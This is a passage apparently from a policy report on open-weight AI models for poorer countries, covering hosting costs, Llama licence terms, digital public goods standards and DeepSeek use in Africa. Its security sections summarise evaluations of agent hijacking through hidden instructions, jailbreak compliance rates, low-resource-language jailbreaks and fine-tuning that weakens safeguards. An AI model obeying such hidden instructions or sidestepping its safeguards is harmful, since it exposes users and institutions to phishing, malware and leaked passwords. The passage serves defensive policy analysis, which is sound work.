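Moonshot's own experience supports the claim. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Any customer it turned away could go to a host that had enough chips.

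However, hosts spend much of their revenue on chips and power. Because they all sell the same model, competition should push its price down towards the cost of running it. At K3's release, seven hosts were selling it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and most charged exactly what Moonshot charged. Wallstreetcn finds this odd, because hosts have different costs and are free to set their own prices, but it has no evidence that Moonshot fixed their prices. New hosts may have copied the list price. If hosts keep charging the same price while costs fall, those with the cheapest hardware will make good profits.

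A royalty would also keep competition from lowering the price as far. A host that needs $4.20 to cover its costs can charge $4.20 if the model is free, but it must charge $6 if 30% goes to Moonshot. Moonshot would then take part of the value by contract, without owning the hardware.

The claim is therefore more convincing about where the money is spent than about who profits. Chip makers and hosts receive most of the spending, while Moonshot, its investors and product companies compete for the rest. For poorer countries, the location of the hardware may matter more than how the money is divided, because they have so little data-centre capacity that most of what their ministries spend on tokens goes abroad.

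That doesn't make it a bad purchase, any more than profits going to Switzerland make imported medicine a bad purchase for a Kenyan clinic. The ministry's server costs $45,000 a month, or $540,000 a year. At K3's list price, the same money would buy answers to 45 million questions from a host, enough for over 12 years at the Kenyan helpdesk's volume. *If open source is to win* notes that research funders sometimes pay to train models but much less often to run them. A donor who wants people to benefit from K3 could do a great deal by paying for a few health services to use it.

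### Whether lower prices are the benefit

Another reply to the worry about profits is that cheaper AI helps poor users, no matter who gets rich from it. This is true for a service that already works. When the price of the helpdesk's mix of tokens falls from $6 to $4 per million, the helpdesk saves $1,200 a month, about 11 times Ethiopia's monthly GDP per head, and could spend the money on another nurse.

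Customers save in proportion to how much they use, though, so a software company that uses 100 billion tokens a month saves $200,000 from the same price cut. People in richer countries use AI more and their companies have more to spend on it, so they probably receive most of the total saving in dollars. But a dollar saved does more good in an Ethiopian clinic, so the benefit may be divided less unequally than the money.

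It is also hard to know how much open weights contributed to the fall in prices. A company selling a closed model has reason to charge less when customers can switch to K3.1 Pro, and the identical prices of K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol are consistent with that. But better chips and more efficient models also lower prices. A researcher could test for the effect of open weights by comparing closed models' prices before and after a strong open release, and checking whether they fell more for the kinds of work the open model did well.

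Open weights also don't make AI cheaper for poor countries in particular. Moonshot charges everybody the same US dollar price for its API, before local taxes. Closed companies could help more directly by charging less where incomes are low, as many software companies do. Dennis and colleagues noted in 2025 that no leading AI developer did this for its subscriptions. One difficulty is that customers in rich countries could pretend to be in poorer ones. Hospitals and ministries are easier to identify than individuals, so discounts for public services might be a sensible place to start.

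A price cut helps most where an organisation like Jacaranda already runs a working service and the token bill limits how many questions it can answer. List prices can't be used to tell how common such organisations are. That would require data on how much organisations in each low-income country spend on tokens, which models they buy, and whether they used AI before the price fell. Hosting companies and marketplaces have much of this in their billing records and could publish totals by country without naming customers. Governments would need to add what they pay for local hardware, power and engineers, since the assumed prices in the ministry example could easily be wrong by half. The cost of a *correct* answer in Amharic or Hausa is the hardest figure to get, because someone has to read and judge the answers.

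## Meta's Llama licence and the digital public goods standard

A recipient that can afford to run a model still needs the legal right to use it. The Nigerian, Latin American and Kenyan projects that built on Meta's Llama had to accept Meta's terms. Those terms are more generous than a closed service's, but they do not meet the usual definition of open-source AI or a UN-backed alliance's standard for a "digital public good".

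### What Meta's licence asks of recipients

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) lets people use, copy, change and share the model without paying royalties. Under its best-known condition, a company must ask Meta for a separate licence if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. Meta can refuse at its sole discretion. When the same threshold appeared in the licence for Llama 2, Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals.

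A local start-up can ignore the 700-million-user clause. Meta counts users only at a version's release date, so a start-up that passed the threshold later could keep using that version. Large firms in most poorer countries are also below the threshold. MTN, Africa's biggest phone company, has roughly 300 million customers. Only China and India have more than 700 million people, so a ministry anywhere else could hardly reach the threshold. The clause might affect an Indian ministry if a court counted all the government's online services together.

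The use policy affects more of what governments do. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids military use, espionage and the operation of critical infrastructure, as well as fraud, malware and other crimes. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company in Burlington, which may not use Llama to manage the city's grid. A state electricity company in Ghana would face the same ban, although it could still use Llama to answer questions about bills. A large phone company probably could not use Llama to run its network.

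For a health start-up, the relevant bans are on practising medicine without authorisation and on handling people's health information without a legal right to do so, which mostly repeat national law. An agency that wants to do something the policy forbids can write to Meta, which considers requests case by case, and this negotiation is much smaller than one over a treaty.

The policy also forbids users from removing safety measures. But Meta cannot see how people use a downloaded copy, so it has to rely on their honesty or on someone reporting them. A ministry with auditors is therefore more likely to comply than a fraudster.

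The naming duties apply to distributors of any size. A product that contains Llama must prominently display "Built with Llama". A developer who distributes a model made with Llama or its outputs must begin that model's name with "Llama". AI Singapore's Llama-SEA-LION fits this rule, but a name like UlizaLlama would not satisfy the Llama 4 version because the word comes at the end. A government launching a "sovereign" model may not want an American brand at the front of its name, even though compliance costs almost nothing.

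According to Meta, the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't let people use the models' outputs to train other AI models. A ministry with an assistant built on Llama 3 therefore can't freely use the assistant's past answers to train a replacement from another company, which makes changing suppliers harder. Meta dropped this restriction with Llama 3.1.

The European Union is the only region Meta excludes by name. Its use policy gives people domiciled there, and companies based there, no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Europeans can still use finished products that contain the models. A Kenyan start-up can build such a product and sell it in Europe, but a Belgian software company could not take up the licence to build one for Kenya. Poorer countries lose little from this, but it shows that a company can exclude a whole region with one paragraph in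 a use policy. The licence also requires users to obey trade laws, so US sanctions could create a further exclusion that the text doesn't state.

A ministry's lawyers may worry more about the clauses near the end of the licence, which require users to protect Meta against third-party claims over their use of the model and give California courts exclusive jurisdiction over disputes. Governments often need special approval to accept open-ended liability or a foreign court's jurisdiction. A start-up would probably accept these terms without considering them, but it is also the least able to pay a claim.

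Meta can end the licence if a user breaks any of its terms, and the user must then delete the model. A ministry that lost its licence would still have a working copy but no right to run it, so it could keep using the model only by ignoring the contract.

The terms on Meta's website can also change. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that tracks companies' terms, lists a harmless August edit to the Llama 3 licence that changed only web addresses, including that of the use policy. But because the licence incorporates the policy by pointing to a web page, it may be unclear whether a stricter policy posted there would apply to a model a recipient already has. Recipients would be sensible to save dated copies of both documents with the weights.

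Meta has since used two other kinds of terms. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". In October it released an 816-billion-parameter model under a new Meta licence. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes that licence as having "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. The smaller model, which a clinic or a small ministry could more easily run, therefore has the simpler terms.

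### How open weights differ from open-source AI

When asked whether Llama is open source, Meta answers that it uses a "bespoke commercial license". The most widely cited test of whether an AI system is open source is the definition that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published in October 2024 after a two-year consultation. The OSI is a nonprofit that has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University (UNU) report, the AI definition requires that people be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to change it, and to share it with or without changes.

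People need a system's components to make full use of these freedoms, so the definition requires the model's parameters, the code used to train and run it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It doesn't require the developer to publish data that it cannot legally share. A system that meets only some of the requirements does not meet the definition.

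Permissive software licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 are much older than this definition. They let people do nearly anything with the material, including selling it inside a closed product, as long as they keep the legal notices. A company that releases weights under such a licence removes the restrictions on their use, but it may still withhold the training code and data.

| | Llama 4 licence | Weights under MIT or Apache 2.0 | System that meets the OSI definition |
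|---|---|---|---|
| **Use** | Most purposes, apart from the banned uses; the largest companies must ask | Any purpose | Any purpose |
| **Study** | The weights and the code Meta supplies | The weights and whatever else the developer publishes | The weights, the training code and detailed information about the data |
| **Change** | Fine-tuning, but not removing safety measures | Any change to the weights | Any change to the weights, or building an equivalent system |
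| **Share** | With the licence, Meta's notices and the required names | With the licence and notices | With or without changes |

Llama fails the OSI test on two counts, because Meta restricts some uses and discloses too little about the training data. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 4* records Meta's description of that data as a "mix of publicly available" and other material. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* adds that the mix includes public posts from Facebook and Instagram and people's conversations with Meta AI. A Nigerian researcher cannot tell from these descriptions how many of the posts were in Hausa or which medical texts the model was trained on.

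Many people use "open source" more loosely than the OSI does. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls Meta's new model open source because the weights have an Apache licence, which isn't enough on its own under the OSI definition.

### What makes an AI system a digital public good

Development agencies often look beyond a tool's licence to whether it is lawful, safe and useful to people in poorer countries. The Digital Public Goods Alliance tries to answer these questions with a standard and a public registry. Norway, Sierra Leone, the UN children's agency UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT set up the alliance in 2019, and by early 2026 the registry listed 241 verified products, according to Stinckwich and colleagues.

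An applicant has to meet nine requirements. The product must:

- help to advance the UN's Sustainable Development Goals;
- have an approved open licence;
- have a clear owner;
- work without depending on closed components that nobody can replace;
- come with documentation;
- let users extract non-personal data in a non-proprietary format;
- comply with privacy and other laws;
- follow open standards and good practice;
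- prevent harm "by design".

The alliance wrote these rules mainly for ordinary software and data. A reviewer can't find out what a model does by reading its weights, as they could with a program's code. The training data may contain private or copyrighted material that the developer can't publish. Much of the harm depends on how people use a model after its release, when the applicant may no longer know who is using it.

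In 2025 the alliance updated the standard for AI, drawing on recommendations from a working group that it ran with UNICEF. The group proposed using the OSI definition as a pass-or-fail test for models. It also wanted applicants to supply a risk assessment, a guide to responsible use, an estimate of the carbon emissions from training, and evidence that they had tested for problems such as bias and weak security. It rejected licences that ban harmful uses, because developers can't reliably enforce the bans. One expert told the UNU researchers that such licences can create a "false sense of security". The group instead set safety requirements that a reviewer can check before release.

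It is less clear how much training data the standard requires developers to share. Stinckwich and colleagues say the working group accepts samples, synthetic data or controlled access where full publication is impossible, but elsewhere in the same report they criticise a "mandate for fully open training data". If the standard does require fully open data, a health charity such as Jacaranda Health could qualify only by publishing mothers' private questions, which it has a duty to protect. The more flexible approach might let it submit artificial examples instead.

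The UNU assessment, commissioned by the Asian Development Bank and published in July 2026, found that the alliance had not formally recognised any AI systems. This is probably still the best available count, but much of its evidence dates from 2025, and a single approval would make it out of date. At the end of 2025, a small number of AI systems were under tentative review, and the alliance planned to revisit its AI rules during 2026.

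None of the thousands of AI models available to download had yet passed the main test for a digital public good. Few AI teams had applied, so the standard may not be impossible to meet, but the lack of approved models shows that governments have delivered less than they promised. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to developing and sharing open AI models that benefit society as a whole.

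Llama and models built on it would struggle to meet the digital public goods standard because of the licence alone. A charity that fine-tunes Llama on a million local health questions is still bound by Meta's terms, which are not an approved open licence. It could use the same questions to fine-tune a model with a permissive licence, but it would still need enough information about that model's original training data.

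### Whether weights alone are enough

Critics of the loose use of "open" think it gives companies credit for more than they have given away. In a policy brief to the G20, the European think tank Open Future complains of "open-washing" and argues that transparency and reproducibility require more than publishing weights. A ministry might choose Llama because it is called "open" and learn about the infrastructure ban or the jurisdiction of Californian courts only when its lawyers review the contract. Meanwhile, Meta gains goodwill and has its name displayed on other people's products.

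Developers who use these models, however, can point out that they have rarely needed the missing training data and code. Jacaranda and Awarri both adapted Llama without them. The freedom to rebuild a model is also worth little to someone who can't afford to train it. At $3 per chip-hour, training the Llama 3.1 family would have cost about $118 million.

This is a strong argument about direct use, but it leaves out the people who might inspect a model on the ministry's behalf. Most people who use open-source software never read its code, yet they benefit when someone else finds a security hole. Similarly, one university with access to the training data could check whether a model learned from outdated medical guidance, and every health ministry could use the result. Nobody has measured how often such checks would find something serious, so it's hard to estimate how much the missing information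 matters.

The UNU researchers also surveyed 37 experts about what matters in an AI digital public good. Respondents rated free access without interference from third parties highest, at 4.70 out of 5. They rated being free of charge lowest, at 4.03, although those from countries less prepared for AI rated it higher than others did. The top rating favors Apache-style terms over Meta's, and the difference between countries suggests that price matters more where money is short. Neither finding should carry much weight, because the sample was small and consisted of experts rather than nurses or farmers.

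A free Llama model seems to be very useful to most recipients, as the builders argue, but the critics seem to be right that it is not open source. Supporters lose nothing by calling it "open-weight", and procurement officers would then know to check the licence terms.

### Who should get local-language data for free

Complete openness can hurt the people who supply the data. Suppose volunteers in Kano record a thousand hours of Hausa speech and publish it under a permissive licence. A local start-up can use the recordings, but so can Google, which has far more computing power and could sell a finished product back to Kano before the start-up has built its own. The volunteers may get a better product, but they get no income and no say in what Google does with their voices.

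Critics call this data extraction, or data colonialism. Open Future shares this worry and cites an essay by Papa Reo, a Māori language project in New Zealand, that describes OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper as another case study in colonisation. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster behind Papa Reo, wrote its own Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) Licence for its language data. The broadcaster looks after the recordings on the community's behalf, decides who may use them, and expects that use to benefit Māori. It argues that simply opening the data would mostly help people who already have the money and equipment to exploit it.

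Researchers at the University of Pretoria led work on an African alternative, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, whose Igbo name refers to raising up a community. Under the licence, people in Africa and other developing countries can use the data on easy terms, while users in rich countries must give the community money or another agreed benefit in return.

The African licence uses the same legal device as Meta's 700-million-user clause, since small or poor users get the material freely and powerful ones have to negotiate. Anyone who objects to Meta's clause simply because it treats users differently should object to the African licence too. A better objection is that Meta's clause protects one of the world's richest companies from competitors, whereas the African licence is meant to help a language community get a share of the value of its own speech.

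The OSI's freedoms apply to everyone, so they do not allow that distinction. The digital public goods standard also requires an open licence for data, so a collection that charges foreign companies would presumably not qualify. A community may therefore have to choose between a label that could attract donors and terms that could bring in revenue.

Charging outsiders can also hurt a language's speakers. If recording a collection costs $100,000 and five foreign companies each pay $20,000 to use it, the community can afford to make another. But if the companies decide the language isn't worth $20,000, their products stay bad at it, and the speakers who use those products lose out. This is a real danger for small languages. It could also hurt local developers such as Awarri, which relied on foreign companies' models to translate its training data.

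A community has the strongest bargaining position when its data exist nowhere else, as with private recordings or a helpdesk's stored questions, because it can refuse to hand them over. A licence offers much weaker protection for data already on the web. A company can gather news articles without asking anyone, and the community might then have to prove in a foreign court that the company broke the law.

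Users who sue Meta claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe their intellectual property or other rights lose their Llama licence on the day they file. A language group that had built an assistant on Llama, and came to believe that Meta had trained on its recordings, would have to give up its right to run the assistant to sue.

Controlled access might settle part of the conflict. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend a standard that assesses how open each part of an AI system is, and a separate route for looking after data in the public interest. For example, the alliance could let reviewers inspect a community's recordings under supervision, then recognise a freely available model trained on them. Anyone could use the model, but companies would still have to ask for the recordings. The community would have to decide whether to accept that rich companies could also use the model for free.

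## DeepSeek in Africa and the risks to states with weak institutions

DeepSeek publishes its models under the MIT licence, which imposes far fewer conditions than Meta's licence for Llama. Its free chatbot has won users in Africa, including in countries with few people who could test a model or respond to an attack. These countries could gain a lot from free AI, but they would struggle to deal with any fraud, hacking or errors it brought.

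### How widely Africans use DeepSeek

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) provides the most widely quoted estimate, which is that DeepSeek's use in Africa in the second half of 2025 was two to four times the level in other regions. Microsoft works from anonymised data on how people use its own products. Press reports differ on Microsoft's estimates for individual countries. AP's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* gives DeepSeek 11–14% of the market in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger, while a Financial Times article, *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*, gives it 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe.

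Even the higher share represents few people, because Microsoft estimates that only 6.8% of working-age Ethiopians used any generative AI in that period. If DeepSeek's market share is its share of those users, between 0.7% and 1.2% of working-age Ethiopians used it. The 6.8% is uncertain. It is probably a regional estimate, because Microsoft lists the same figure for eight countries in the region, from Sudan to Tanzania.

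Other methods give very different estimates. StatCounter web-analytics data published on Voronoi, a chart-sharing site, put DeepSeek at 0.01% of chatbot use in Africa in February 2026, against 79.2% for ChatGPT. StatCounter usually counts the clicks that chatbots send to other websites, so it would miss people who read DeepSeek's answers without following a link. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, counted visits from 135 countries to the websites of 20 American and Chinese AI services, but their data end in May 2025. Bright Simons, a Ghanaian analyst whom the Financial Times consulted, sees no rigorous way to tell whether DeepSeek leads in Africa.

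None of these methods can show how many Africans run downloaded DeepSeek weights. Conversable Economist (2026) points out that web traffic misses organisations that download a model and use it privately, and Microsoft does not separate the two kinds of use. But the reasons Microsoft gives for DeepSeek's growth mostly concern the app. It is free and doesn't require a credit card, and Chinese companies such as Huawei promote it through deals with African telecoms firms. According to AP, it is also the default chatbot on some Chinese phones.

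Few African developers have the hardware to run a large model themselves. A Brookings essay on AI safety in Africa cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for machine-learning competitions. Only 1% of respondents had a suitable chip on their premises, and 4% paid for one in the cloud. The rest used ordinary laptops or free online tools. A laptop can run a cut-down version of a DeepSeek model but not the full one.

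Most African users of DeepSeek therefore probably depend on a hosted service, which the company can withdraw and which sends their questions to servers in China. DeepSeek's popularity shows that people want free AI, but it provides little evidence about the benefits of open weights.

### What government testers found

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published the most detailed tests of Chinese open models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and that one American model did similar work for 35% less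 on average.

The security results matter more to a ministry that wants an AI agent to read its email. In a hijacking attack, an attacker hides instructions in a message or document, and the agent that reads it follows them. Hijacked agents in CAISI's simulation sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

The table combines CAISI's DeepSeek results with those from three later reports on newer models: CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Z.ai was formerly called Zhipu. A dash means that the report gives no result.

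| Model | Hijacking | Harmful requests | Chinese Communist Party claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 12 times as likely as American frontier models to obey hidden instructions | Answered 94% when testers used a common jailbreak; American models answered 8% | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading claims as American ones |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | – | – | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic |
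| GLM-5.2 | Resisted all 31 publicly known attacks | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of 10 tasks that involved writing attack code | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | Attempted the hacking tasks despite its safeguards | – |

GLM-5.2 also withstood attacks that CAISI designed for it for longer than other open models did, though not for as long as closed American models. A ministry choosing a model in 2026 therefore had a safer option than DeepSeek's 2025 releases. It still needed to monitor which questions the model would answer, because GLM-5.2 responded to sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

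These tests measured the models' own safeguards, which anyone with the weights can remove. Good scores are reassuring about ordinary users and a ministry's own service, but they are weak evidence of what a determined criminal could do with the same weights.

For criminals, the model's ability matters more. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 attempted a 32-step attack in a simulated company network. On average, K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in browser software, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking,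 down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

CAISI is not a neutral judge of Chinese products. When it published the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Nine months later he signed the order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. CAISI has since become CAISSI, whose duties include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

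This interest probably affects what CAISI chooses to test more than the numbers it reports. For example, its censorship test scores models on the Chinese Communist Party's claims, but a Kenyan official might also want to know how American models describe American foreign policy. In the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI ran the American models with their companies' filters on and GLM-5.2 without filters. That is a fair comparison for a buyer choosing between the two arrangements, but it doesn't show which underlying model is safer.

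There are still good reasons to take the measurements seriously. CAISI has published results that favour Chinese models, including one on GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, but cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Britain's institute, which belongs to an American ally but has its own staff and tests, reached similar conclusions about hacking. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private security company Irregular, also found K3 more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks. Lutnick's advice against foreign AI is less useful in Africa, where nearly every country would have to rely on foreign AI whichever side it bought from.

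### Harms so far and what caused them

Some of the clearest evidence of AI-assisted fraud involves a hosted service. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a June 2025 OpenAI report, describes a group, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write fake job offers in several languages, including Swahili and Kinyarwanda. OpenAI could see the messages and ban the accounts. A developer would have no such record of a group using a downloaded model, so the known cases probably understate the role of open models in fraud.

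Hackers have also used hosted models to attack governments. In February 2026, Bloomberg cited research by the security company Gambit in reporting that a hacker had used Anthropic's Claude to steal data from Mexican government agencies. The evidence that open models can do something similar comes mainly from simulations, such as the one K3 completed in one of ten attempts.

A one-in-ten success rate would be more worrying if an attacker could try many targets. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of breaking into at least one of n similar networks would be

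1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 65% for 10 networks and 88% for 20. Attempts are cheap, too. UK AISI estimates that a long attack run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

This calculation overstates the danger to a well-defended bank. K3 started with access to the network, which was built with a route for the attack and had no staff or software defending it. A ministry with no security team may resemble the simulation more closely, but an attacker would still have to gain access to its network first.

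Open weights are clearly a cause of sexual deepfakes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, found nearly 35,000 downloadable models adapted to imitate particular individuals, almost all of them women. The models had been downloaded about 15 million times. They were adapted from open image models, so they are not evidence against language models such as DeepSeek's R1.

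Hosted services can cause the same harm. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children. Both governments restored access after X promised changes. Governments have no similar way to block an image model that someone runs on a home computer.

Political deepfakes are harder to trace to the kind of tool that made them. In 2025, AI-made music videos appeared to show stars such as Beyoncé praising Ibrahim Traoré, Burkina Faso's military ruler. Viewers can't tell from such videos whether the maker used a downloaded model or a website, so the videos aren't evidence that one is riskier than the other.

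The same is true of the invented citations in South Africa's withdrawn AI policy, which could have come from almost any model. The Nigerian model's bad Yoruba translations are more closely linked to open weights, but evaluators found them in a test, before the errors could affect anyone's benefits or medical care.

Embedded censorship comes from the model's training, so it can appear in both the app and the downloaded weights. Kimi K2 Thinking's low censorship scores in Spanish and Arabic suggest that many foreign users would rarely notice it. A finance ministry that wanted a summary of its debts to China should still test the model on that subject. If the answers were slanted, a ministry with the weights could retrain the model, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, while someone using DeepSeek's app could only switch to another service.

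### Why weak institutions add to the risk

A state can respond to a cyberattack only if someone notices it. Interpol's *Africa Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2025* found that only 30% of the countries surveyed had a system for reporting cyber incidents, and 19% had a database of threats. If victims have nowhere to report a fraud, officials may not learn that it is spreading. The lack of records also makes it hard to say how much harm AI has already done in these countries.

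UK AISI notes that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare, but this mainly helps those who can use the best closed models during that time. Anthropic's June expansion of Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted defenders, covered institutions in only 15 countries. An agency outside such programmes may first get a strong hacking model on the day that criminals can download it. Slow maintenance also reduces the time to prepare, since an agency that updates its software once a year waits six months on average for a fix, about as long as the whole gap.

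Language is another weakness, because developers have written and tested most of their safeguards in English. A model may understand a harmful request in another language but fail to refuse it. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4 complied with 53% of harmful requests in Zulu, but fewer than 1% of the same requests in English. GPT-4 was a closed model, so the problem isn't limited to open-weight models, and newer models may do better. In 2025 a group of government AI institutes tested two open models in ten languages, including Swahili, and found that the strength of the safeguards still varied by language, as did the reliability of the AI systems that graded the answers.

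Good general performance in a language can hide this problem. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that CAISI's evaluations include a knowledge test in 14 languages, among them Swahili and Yoruba. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 82.2% and GPT-5 scored 87.7%. But a model that answers geography questions well in Yoruba can still help a Yoruba-speaking fraudster, and CAISI's published security results have no score for Yoruba.

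*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that developers can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. A health charity that trains a model on thousands of local questions might end up with one that answers questions about pregnancy better but refuses fewer dangerous requests. The charity would have to repeat the safety tests after training, preferably in the languages its patients use.

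When a downloaded model fails, the recipient usually has nobody to hold liable. DeepSeek releases its models under the MIT licence, which provides them "as is" and disclaims liability for damage. If a benefits office denies people payments because of a model's error, the government will have to compensate them itself. A paid hosting service usually limits its liability too, but it comes with a contract and a support desk. A government can get some of this protection for an open model by hiring a local company to run it and take responsibility for faults.

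The office also has to maintain the model. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* explains that an organisation running GLM-5.2 itself must control who uses it, keep logs, watch for misuse and test it for weaknesses. A ministry that installed R1-0528 in 2025 will still have a model that is easy to hijack, even though better ones now exist. Somebody has to know about the weakness, choose a replacement and check that the ministry's tools still work with it. Until then, a sensible precaution is to let the model draft emails but not send them or open files on its own.

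### Whether refusing open models would protect a state

A state can't protect itself from foreign criminals by refusing to use open models. A fraud group in Cambodia can download DeepSeek's weights whether or not Kenya's health ministry does. If Kenya banned the model, it would lose the benefits and remain exposed to fraud, including from local criminals, who could still download the weights.

This is a good reply to concerns about fraud, hacking and deepfakes, but it doesn't cover harms from the state's own use. A ministry can prevent its email from being hijacked through DeepSeek by keeping the model out of its email system, and a clinic can avoid giving patients a chatbot's bad advice by not using one. These harms depend heavily on which model the government chooses and how it introduces the model. It can start with low-risk tasks, such as translating public leaflets for staff to check.

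The reply also does not settle whether the developer should release the weights. If release exposes people in Kenya to fraud that Kenya cannot prevent, those people have a reason to want a say before it happens.

Publishing model weights also helps defenders. When closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July 2026 break-in, its staff could use GLM-5.2 instead. Z.ai has recorded 2,436 security flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). When the projects' maintainers fix these flaws, an agency in Malawi can install the same updates as one in Germany.

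However, the agency must install them, and an attacker needs to find only one computer that the agency missed. Hugging Face also had engineers who knew what to ask GLM-5.2. Equal access to a model is therefore likely to help well-staffed defenders first. Poorer states would benefit more if a regional team used the model on their behalf and sent each agency a short list of urgent fixes.

Open models also let local researchers look for harms that foreign developers miss. The Brookings essay recommends teams of African evaluators who would test models in their own languages and design "stress tests" around African conditions. It describes serious obstacles, including a lack of chips, frequent power cuts and little funding for safety research. It suggests that researchers seek money from development projects by showing how an unsafe model could damage a school or health programme.

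The essay counts API access as a form of open access, and some of its complaints apply mainly to models that a developer still controls. Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher interviewed for the essay, says his requests for access to models meet with scepticism. He wouldn't have to ask for a model whose weights are public. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on rented servers instead of using Z.ai's API.

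Testing is also much cheaper than running a public service, because researchers need the hardware only briefly. GLM-5.2 has about 700 billion parameters, and the version CAISI used fits on eight large chips. At the $6 per chip-hour assumed earlier for Kimi K3, renting them for a week would cost about $8,000 (8 chips × $6 × 168 hours). If native speakers then checked 1,000 answers in each of ten languages, at 20 answers an hour and $10 an hour, the work would take 500 hours and cost another $5,000. Few individual researchers could pay $13,000 for every major release, but the African Union or a group of universities could, and every ministry on the continent could use the results.

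## The US-UAE agreements and the safety conditions a negotiated transfer can carry

Critics of open release prefer negotiated access because the supplier can then require recipients to keep logs, check users' identities or admit inspectors. The fullest example so far is the agreements that the United States, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and companies from both countries have made since 2024. These mostly cover AI chips and cloud services rather than model weights, and the UAE is far richer than most recipient states.

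### What the UAE received and promised

In the first agreement, made in April 2024, Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The UAE's national security adviser oversees G42, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024), so a deal with the company is close to a deal with the state. A few months earlier, G42 had announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms and selling its investments in China. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* describes this as a response to US concerns about Chinese access to American technology.

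G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure (Microsoft, 2024). The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, binds the companies rather than the governments. In a later account of its spending in the UAE, Microsoft says the agreement covers cyber and physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers' identities.

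Microsoft needed US export licences to bring in the chips. Under President Biden it obtained licences for the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, and in September 2025, under President Trump, for another 60,400. Both figures are A100 equivalents, so the actual number of newer, faster chips is smaller. Microsoft uses the chips in its own data centres to serve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers.

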